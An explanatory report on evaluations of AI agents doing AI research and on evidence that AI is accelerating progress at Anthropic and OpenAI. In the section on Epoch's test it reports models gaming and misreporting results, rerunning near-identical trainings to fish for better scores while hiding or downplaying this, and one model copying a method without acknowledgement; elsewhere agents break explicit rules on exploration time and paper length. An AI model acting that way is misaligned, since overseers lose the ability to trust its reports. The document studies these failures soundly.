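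These answers are compatible with an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes because a researcher can run several agents at once and keep only the work that succeeds. Staff told OpenAI that agents had cut the time needed to try out an experimental tool from several days to one. But the answers are about hypothetical trades and come from people who work for the company that makes the agents. A trial that assigned AI at random would be much better evidence, but people who would trade two-fifths of their team to keep their agents are unlikely to volunteer for one.

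## Testing whether AI can do AI research

The trend in task length alone is too slow to produce superintelligence within a year or two, so people who expect it that soon usually assume that progress will accelerate once AI takes over AI research. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* explains the reasoning of Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. He thinks fewer than a hundred people may be behind the biggest advances in AI today. A company whose AI matched one of them could run thousands or millions of copies, and each generation of AI could design the next. One estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, is that progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast, but Davidson thinks the increase could be much larger.

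How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the work it can do. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then becomes ten times as fast, however many copies of the AI the company runs. If AI does only half the work, research becomes twice as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI also thinks tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time, and that a shortage of computing power could too.

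### The stages of the work

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into six stages and more than sixty tasks. The stages are deciding which problem to work on, designing an approach, building the code and datasets, running the experiments, analyzing the results and communicating the findings. Epoch's staff rated how far AI has automated each task, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. A 2 means that AI speeds up a person who still directs and reviews everything, and a 4 means that AI does most of the task while a person supervises.

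The ratings are subjective, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some tasks may disappear instead of being automated, since AI systems might not need to write each other memos. But the stages help interpret test results, because a high score at one stage may be a poor predictor of performance at another. In OpenAI's data, as summarized by TechRadar, agents succeeded on 69 percent of communication tasks but only 43 percent of building tasks.

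Four tests from July to October 2026 cover different parts of the work.

| What the AI had to do | Decide | Design | Build | Run | Analyze | Communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a training method | Goal given | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choose experiments | Problem given | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Speed up an existing program | Goal given | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answer an open research question | Question given | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

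In all four, people chose the problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing that choice by comparing more than 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with the papers that researchers in the same areas wrote in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding the broad directions that people were pursuing than at turning them into concrete approaches. However, this measure would count a brilliant idea that nobody else had as a mismatch.

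One problem with asking experts to judge proposals is that they disagree. Anthropic built a set of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and looked for cases where experienced researchers agreed on the better one. Even so, it estimates that a human researcher would agree with the set's answers only 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent a technique as good as one people recently invented. AI agents had to improve post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a paper that the first two models tested had not been exposed to.

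In reinforcement learning, a model that writes a program usually gets a single number as its reward, such as 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. That number doesn't show which line was wrong, but often there is also an error message. SDPO, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), turns such messages into a much more detailed training signal. It needs no separate teacher, because the model itself acts as the teacher after seeing the feedback.

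Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and no internet access. Each had to beat a strong existing method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the gain from SDPO. But Sol's method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from repeated runs that Epoch ruled out. With similar training times and without those runs, the figure was 15 percent, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying older methods it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

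Both models also exaggerated their results. When they struggled, they repeated almost identical training runs, which makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its reruns at all. Owen and Bye point out that a person would have to check all of the research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

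Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the task was more like remembering than inventing. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the models had trouble implementing a known idea as well as coming up with a new one.

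The main weakness of Epoch's test is that it has used only one human invention so far. Epoch also chose a successful paper, and many capable researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would have found nothing as good. Sol's 15 percent therefore doesn't mean that it has 15 percent of a typical researcher's ability. The choice of paper is a weaker explanation for the failures of models with knowledge of SDPO, since they didn't have to invent the method. Poor results also aren't limited to SDPO. *ResearchGym* (2026), an earlier test, withheld the main method of five papers from 2025, and an agent based on GPT-5 beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs.

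### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a narrower skill and got a much better result. It measured how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results when another model does the programming. The model under test, the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, writes the program, runs it on one Nvidia H100 GPU and reports the results. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill couldn't affect the comparison.

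The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could take up to 120 hours overall and use up to 40 hours of GPU time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts used the same Coder but could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret them. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard.

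The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the GPU time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the GPU time the model needed. If the expert reaches their final score after 40 hours and the model reaches the same score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model never reaches the expert's final score, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. For example, if the model took 40 hours to reach its final score and the expert passed that score after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

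Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It was therefore more efficient than the best expert attempts, though perhaps only slightly. An average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

Final scores haven't accelerated in the same way. Relative to the expert's score, they have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period. Both trends can hold because a model can reach the expert's score much sooner without improving much on it afterward. If one model matches the expert in 20 hours and finishes 5 percent ahead, and its successor matches the expert in 10 hours and finishes 10 percent ahead, the multiplier has doubled but the final score has hardly changed. The multiplier matters more to a company that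 wants the same result sooner, and the final score matters more to one that wants a discovery its experts couldn't make.

The choice affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their multiplier and its recent trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that the eight tasks represent research at the leading companies and that the fast trend continues.

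The tasks favour AI in one important way, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed them to give quick feedback and easily verified results, whereas a researcher at a large company may wait weeks for an answer that is still ambiguous. The check for cheating also has a weak point, because people reviewed only the submissions that an agent based on Opus 5.5 had flagged. The agent flagged none of the final submissions from the leading models, including Opus 5.5.

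### Speeding up a program that people have already improved

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. In July METR (2026) used the contest to introduce the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to make quick gains and then run out of ideas, so they achieve more than people do with budgets below the horizon and less with budgets above it.

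METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contestants said they had spent about 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8 percent, or roughly 14 hours for each 1 percent. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for the other records and settled on 16 hours for each 1 percent. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

METR then had six models try to speed up the program that held the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds, spending up to $10,000 on a single run. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest expenditure horizon, $3,300. At $2,500 per percent, a person spending that amount would be expected to make the program about 1.3 percent faster, and Opus 4.8 had achieved about the same by that point. It finished at about 1.5 percent, compared with the 4 percent expected of a person spending $10,000. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. Two older models,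 GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had horizons of zero because their apparent gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements.

The horizon is very sensitive to the assumed human cost.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Speedup at that point |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% |

A fourfold error in the human cost can therefore change the horizon by a similar factor or by much more, depending on the error's direction. The last column changes less between the second and third rows and is a clearer measure of what the agent contributed, which was the equivalent of one or two ordinary human improvements. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and about half of GPT-5.5's. He admired GPT-5.5's new way of loading data but described the changes overall as "mostly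 fiddling with knobs".

The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage by counting the cost of their experiments but only the cost of labour for the humans. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted much of that. But cheaper experiments would probably not have raised the maximum speedup. The human figure also leaves out the work of outside researchers whose ideas contestants borrowed, so the real cost of human progress may be higher. The test also covers only one small program, which the companies may have used in training their models.

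The same pattern may also hold for newer models. The AI company Prime Intellect ran a NanoGPT speedrun with Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

### Answering an open research question

The other three tests give the agent a score to improve. Much research has no such score, and part of the work is finding out what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research with what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agents could not have memorized the answers, as Astra probably had with SDPO. The papers' authors then graded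 the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents had six days, web access, credits for GPU time and $3,000 to run the model. The agents read the literature, set up the computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers without help. Reviewers rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticized weak experiments, conclusions that the evidence didn't support, and prose so hedged that it obscured what the agents had done.

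AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reported that the agents kept to unpromising lines of work, gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool, and broke explicit rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. Lack of money wasn't the reason, because the agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235. They also had plenty of criticism. They were instructed to use AI reviewing tools, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers found later, and on one paper, ten rounds of self-review never produced a recommendation to accept. A second run, with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, failed in the same ways.

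Two questions are a very small sample, and the grading was not blind. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions themselves, so they may have been quick to find a different approach bizarre. Also, no other human team tried the same questions in six days. A fairer test would mix the agents' papers with papers by people who had the same deadline. That might raise the agents' scores somewhat, but the agents ignored criticism they had already received, which would still count against them.

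### Why the results seem to conflict

The results differ partly because the tests used different models. Opus 4.8 produced the main results in the NanoGPT and shadow evaluations, while the newer Opus 5.5 produced the best result in TasteVal. If the multiplier doubles every three months, a model released six months later would be four times as efficient, and July's failures might already be out of date.

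But newer models can't be the whole explanation, because both October tests included Fable 5.1. It did well at choosing experiments in TasteVal, where its multiplier of about 1.7 was roughly level with the best experts, given the wide interval. In Epoch's test, which required completing a project, it could not get SDPO to work even though it could apparently recall the paper.

Choosing the next experiment, tuning a program and inventing a method are different abilities. Choosing the next experiment is easier when the problem is fixed and every attempt gets a score within hours. Tuning a program also provides a score, but after 78 records most of the easy improvements are gone. To invent a method, a researcher has to think of something that isn't obvious, then keep going through early failures if the idea is good or abandon it if it isn't. Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that works, and the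 agents in the shadow evaluation persisted with methods that didn't.

The budgets also differed, with TasteVal allowing 40 GPU-hours and Epoch allowing 3,000. METR found that agents compare best with people when the budget is small, which is consistent with the agents' early lead in TasteVal and poor finish in Epoch's test. TasteVal also had a separate Coder, a hidden set of test data and two AI monitors that checked the messages in each direction. In Epoch's test the agent ran the whole project and wrote its own account of it, so it had more chances to make mistakes and exaggerate.

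AI companies report that AI already does much of the work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, and that Claude could handle incremental work between major shifts in approach. This is consistent with the tests, in which AI does best at incremental work. But the few decisions people still make may determine all the others. AI can also speed up research a great deal without replacing anyone. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which thezvi discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, attributes most of a rough doubling in the pace of progress to AI.

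### What would show that AI can replace the researcher

A better score on any of the four tests would not be enough to show that AI can do AI research, because people would still have chosen the problem. METR describes a more demanding sign, which is that agents may at some point no longer run out of ideas before people do. No budget would then be large enough to make people the better buy, so the expenditure horizon would no longer exist. If that were true of all the work at a leading AI company, and not just of one small program, the company would have automated AI research by many definitions.

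Even then, people working with agents might do better than agents alone, so the comparison should include both. Suppose a company gives two groups the same agents, the same total budget and six months to find ways to train models with less computing power. One group has only agents, which choose their own problems and decide when to abandon them. The other also includes the company's best researchers. Outside judges then try both groups' methods on a larger model that neither group has used.

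If the group with people cuts the computing needed by 20 percent and the agents alone cut it by 12 percent, AI is assisting the researchers. If both groups cut it by about 20 percent, and the result holds in repeated trials on other kinds of problem, the researchers are adding nothing and AI can replace them. That would be strong evidence for Clark's prediction of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028. The judges would have to accept the agents' work without anyone at the company correcting it first, because AI hasn't replaced researchers if they still have to check every result for cherry-picked scores.

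## Judging whether progress is speeding up

Even AI that only assists researchers can help them build better AI sooner, and the better AI may speed up their work further. Judging forecasts that depend on this feedback requires knowing whether progress has already sped up, and whether it will keep accelerating or settle at a steady, faster pace.

### When growth runs away

A simple model of the feedback has one equation:

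Growth rate of A = k × A^p

- A is the ability of the best AI, set to 1 at the start.
- k is the growth rate at the start.
- p is the strength of the feedback, meaning how much the growth rate depends on the ability AI has already reached.

Dividing both sides by A gives the relative growth rate, k × A^(p − 1). If p is below 1, relative growth falls as ability rises, so AI keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is 1, relative growth stays constant and ability grows exponentially. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and ability reaches infinity after 1 / (k × (p − 1)) years. With k at 1 per year, that happens after 2 years if p is 1.5 and 5 years if p is 1.2.

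That date is only the latest point by which something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips, must slow the growth. *From AGI to ASI* calls this kind of growth hyperbolic and treats the idea that it could last as a strong assumption.

Two opposite effects determine p. Better AI makes research faster, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to A^a, and the work needed for each further 1 percent gain is proportional to A^b. Then p = 1 + a − b. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.5, p is 1.2 and growth runs away. If scarce computing power limits a to 0.3, p is 0.8 and the doublings get slower. People who agree that AI speeds up research can therefore still disagree about whether growth will run away.

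The next table gives the ability that the model predicts for four values of p, with k at 1 per year.

| Time from the start | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| 6 months | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.69 | 1.78 |
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 18 months | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 16 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 7.4 | 12.9 | Infinite |

After three months the four predictions lie within about 3 percent of one another, and no measure of AI ability is that precise. In practice k is also unknown, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart. An exponential curve with k at 1.15 reaches 1.33 after three months and 1.78 after six, almost the same as the runaway curve with p at 1.5. At two years the exponential curve reaches about 10, while the runaway curve goes to infinity.

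The value of p also depends on the scale. If one laboratory measures A and another measures A squared, a process with a p of 1.5 on the first scale has a p of 1.25 on the second. Both laboratories would predict the same blow-up date, but neither could use the other's p with its own measurements. A curve that will eventually flatten into an S shape can also look just like a runaway early on. For all these reasons, a year or two of faster progress can't establish that AI has entered a runaway, though it can rule out some slower possibilities.

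### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that progress has sped up comes from inside Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to excerpts that thezvi quotes, the data included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency and what Anthropic spent on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

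METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that a program or a language model can grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that.

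Much of the case that progress is speeding up rests on models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The internal models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. As thezvi points out, someone with only the public models could still argue that.

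METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. On a simple reading, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

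METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within the next 12 months. It found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

### How far to trust the estimate

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can at least compare the published index with Anthropic's released models. The 80 percent figure is harder to check because Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

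There are some grounds for trusting METR's judgment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR lives on donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free access to their models. METR's team also hadn't expected a large acceleration, because it thought diminishing returns and dependence on computing power would make one difficult. The people who worked on the project still disagree to some extent, but most now think progress has roughly doubled in speed. Evaluators' conclusions deserve more weight when the data changed their minds than when it confirmed what they expected, even if nobody else can see the data.

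The estimate could be too high because the AECI emphasizes work that is easy to check, and progress on messy tasks may have accelerated less. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, making later progress look fast. If a normal pace for those years was 20 percent above Anthropic's actual pace, the estimated acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR also gives reasons why the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has sometimes understated growth in the practical effects of AI.

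Anthropic had described the pace more cautiously in August. It wrote in its public risk report that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. The public wording was therefore defensible but misleading, since most readers would not have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted by KSL.

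The difference between just under 2 and just over 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

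Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied the day METR published its findings. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to specify. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

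### How twelvefold productivity can double progress

In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. They had reported about half that gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In February, the median researcher had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive.

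METR considers the October polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including to its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR had already found in its own trials that software developers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

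Even if the twelvefold figure is right, it is compatible with progress that has only doubled. As an illustration, suppose AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45 percent as it was. A project that used to take 100 days then takes 45 days plus 55/12, or about 50 days in all:

Overall speed-up = 1 / (0.45 + 0.55 / 12) = about 2.0

The 55 percent is an invented figure, chosen because it gives the right answer. The result depends much more on this share than on the factor of 12.

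| Share of work made 12 times as fast | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 |
| 55% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.8 |
| 90% | 5.7 |

Even if AI did the 55 percent instantly, the overall speedup would rise only to 2.2 times. On this account, Anthropic will gain much more from extending AI to new parts of the job than from making it faster at what it already does.

Cotra explains the two numbers differently. She assumes AI speeds up everything researchers do, but their labour is only one of several inputs. A model's capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

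Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra treats the two as equally important, using a standard economic formula in which the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. With the same number of chips, tripling the rate of discovery requires nine times as much effective labour, because the square root of 9 is 3. Her range of 2 to 3 for the increase in discovery therefore becomes 4 to 9 for labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. She arrives at a labour increase of roughly 10 times, close to what the staff report.

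She describes a tenfold gain as a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. This is a much stronger claim than saying each researcher has ten assistants, since ten people rarely accomplish ten times as much as one.

More chips would help a great deal if researchers are already ten times as fast and are waiting for experiments to finish, but if AI can't yet do 45 percent of the work, they wouldn't help much with that part. Anthropic could test which explanation is right by giving some teams a much larger computing budget for a few months and comparing their results with those of similar teams. Cotra's 10 is close to the staff's 12, but this only weakly supports her explanation, because her estimate is rough and METR gives the polls little weight.

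Others had made much lower estimates. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that the company should then be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought this very unlikely. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt put the gain at about 1.6 times, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2. If METR's later estimate is right, progress sped up considerably more in 2026 than such calculations suggested.

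Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that each engineer was contributing 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, but called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed the extra code was as good as the old and applied standard economic models, which all implied that an individual researcher had become more than twice as productive. Some of his METR colleagues disagree. The result depends heavily on the assumption about quality, because AI could double the amount of code by writing ten lines where a person would have written five, without making anyone more productive.

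### The record of OpenAI's pretraining

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. In pretraining, the stage before a company refines a model for particular uses, the model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, in an enormous collection of writing. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's internal record of how well its models do this on text they haven't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code.

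OpenAI calculates this measure, called the loss or log-perplexity, by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens and reversing the sign. A lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37 percent for the correct token. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47 percent.

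The loss record shows a steep acceleration in 2026, which stands out partly because the years before it were so slow. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, but through reasoning and other methods applied after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step doesn't lower its loss, so the record misses most of that progress. The loss is therefore good evidence that pretraining has sped up, but it exaggerates the acceleration in AI as a whole.

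Part of the change could also come from how OpenAI splits text into tokens, since its models switched to a different method after GPT-4. If a passage has a total loss of 1,000, splitting it into 1,100 tokens gives an average loss of 0.91 per token, while splitting it into 1,000 longer tokens gives 1.00. Such a switch could make progress in the earlier years look slower than it was. Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the record is an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible, partly because OpenAI used little test data. The switch can't explain the fall within 2026 unless the method changed again.

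The loss can't fall to zero, because the next token is never fully predictable. Nobody knows the lowest possible value, so it's hard to tell how large an advance a given fall is. Suppose the loss falls from 0.80 to 0.70. If the lowest possible value is 0.60, the model has eliminated half of its avoidable loss, but if it's 0.20, the model has eliminated only a sixth. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports objections from Google DeepMind researchers, who say that a low loss doesn't prove a model is accurate, and from Microsoft's AI chief, who says that different companies' figures aren't directly comparable.

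OpenAI's explanation of its own acceleration is evidence against a runaway so far. In a footnote, the company attributes most of the improvement in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. METR, by contrast, estimates that AI played the main role in Anthropic's acceleration. The two companies may use AI differently, or the two explanations may cover different kinds of work, since OpenAI's footnote is only about pretraining. OpenAI's explanation still implies that pretraining can accelerate sharply without AI doing most of the research.

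Pachocki thinks this could change soon. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when they suddenly began solving them one after another. He thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive in the same way as early as 2027, because researchers in that field have often missed simple ideas for years. He acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. A computer can check a proof without training anything, but testing whether a pretraining idea works at full scale may require a long and expensive run.

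### Other reasons a trend can steepen

AI progress has accelerated before, when AI was doing little of the research. Epoch AI compared four measures of ability and found that progress on three of them accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. Companies were then using more reinforcement learning and giving models more computing power to think before answering. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies hadn't been training models for such conditions.

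So a new method can raise k in the growth equation and leave p unchanged. Progress then speeds up and stays at the new pace until someone finds another method. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024 and includes much of this earlier acceleration, so METR's factor of 2 is measured against a pace that was already fast for the industry. But the late 2025 part of Anthropic's acceleration, for which METR suspects other causes, could be another such change.

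Spending can have a similar effect. After Claude Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's trend, Todd's spring 2026 essay listed explanations other than a feedback loop. The result might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up with competitors. Anthropic might also have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which would have brought progress forward in a way it could not repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was a much larger model.

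Todd named tests in advance. One was whether the next one or two big models would also be above the trend. Anthropic's later internal models were, which makes a fluke unlikely, and METR's data rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Another was whether METR would find an 80 percent time horizon of about six hours for Mythos. METR found four hours, which is weaker evidence of a sudden break.

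AI companies' revenue growth has also accelerated, but some of that acceleration comes from adding together companies that grow at different rates. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. OpenAI's own revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times. If one company has sales of $100 that triple every year and another has sales of $10 that grow tenfold, their total grows 3.6 times in the first year, 4.8 in the second and 6.7 in the third, although neither company has sped up. An industry's average growth rate can rise in the same way when its fastest-growing company becomes a larger part of it.

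### What could slow the loop

*From AGI to ASI* estimates how fast the resources behind AI progress have been growing. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms do the same work with a third of the computation. Multiplying the three gives effective compute, the amount of computing power that would have the same effect without the better algorithms:

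1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

The paper rounds this down to 10. If the trend continued for a decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion. The estimate is deliberately conservative, and the individual factors are uncertain. Other research puts the gain from algorithms at about sixfold a year instead of threefold.

These figures can also be used to estimate how much AI would have to speed up algorithmic progress to double the overall pace. Doubling the pace means achieving two years' growth in one, a factor of 11.25 × 11.25, or about 127. If hardware and spending still contribute their usual factor of 3.75, algorithms have to contribute the remaining factor of 34. At the usual threefold gain per year, that would take about 3.2 years, so algorithms have to improve about 3.2 times as fast. Repeating the calculation with a usual gain of sixfold lowers the requirement to about 2.7 times,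 which is within Cotra's range.

Spending is the factor most likely to weaken, because no company can multiply its budget by 2.5 every year indefinitely. If spending on hardware stopped growing, effective compute would grow only 4.5-fold a year. To compensate, algorithms would have to improve 7.5-fold a year instead of threefold, which is about 1.8 times as fast. AI that nearly doubled the speed of algorithmic research would then only keep overall progress at its old pace. There were signs of strain by the spring of 2026. According to Todd, the price of renting AI chips had risen by 30 percent in four months, after usually falling by around 30 percent a year.

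Growth in effective compute may also improve AI ability less than it seems to. The DeepMind paper leaves open whether ability grows in proportion to effective compute or by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase. In the second case, even very rapid growth would produce steady progress without a runaway. More advanced models may need far more computing power to run, so a company could run fewer copies of each new AI researcher. Customers and research teams also compete for the same chips.

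High-quality human writing could run out as a source of training data, but according to the paper, companies may get past this fairly smoothly by letting models learn from their own actions in simulations and in the real world. In the paper's view, current methods could also reach their natural limits by the end of the decade, or progress could continue without major obstacles until then, producing a thousandfold increase in effective compute. METR's search for bottlenecks covered only one company and the next 12 months, so its findings are compatible with either outcome.

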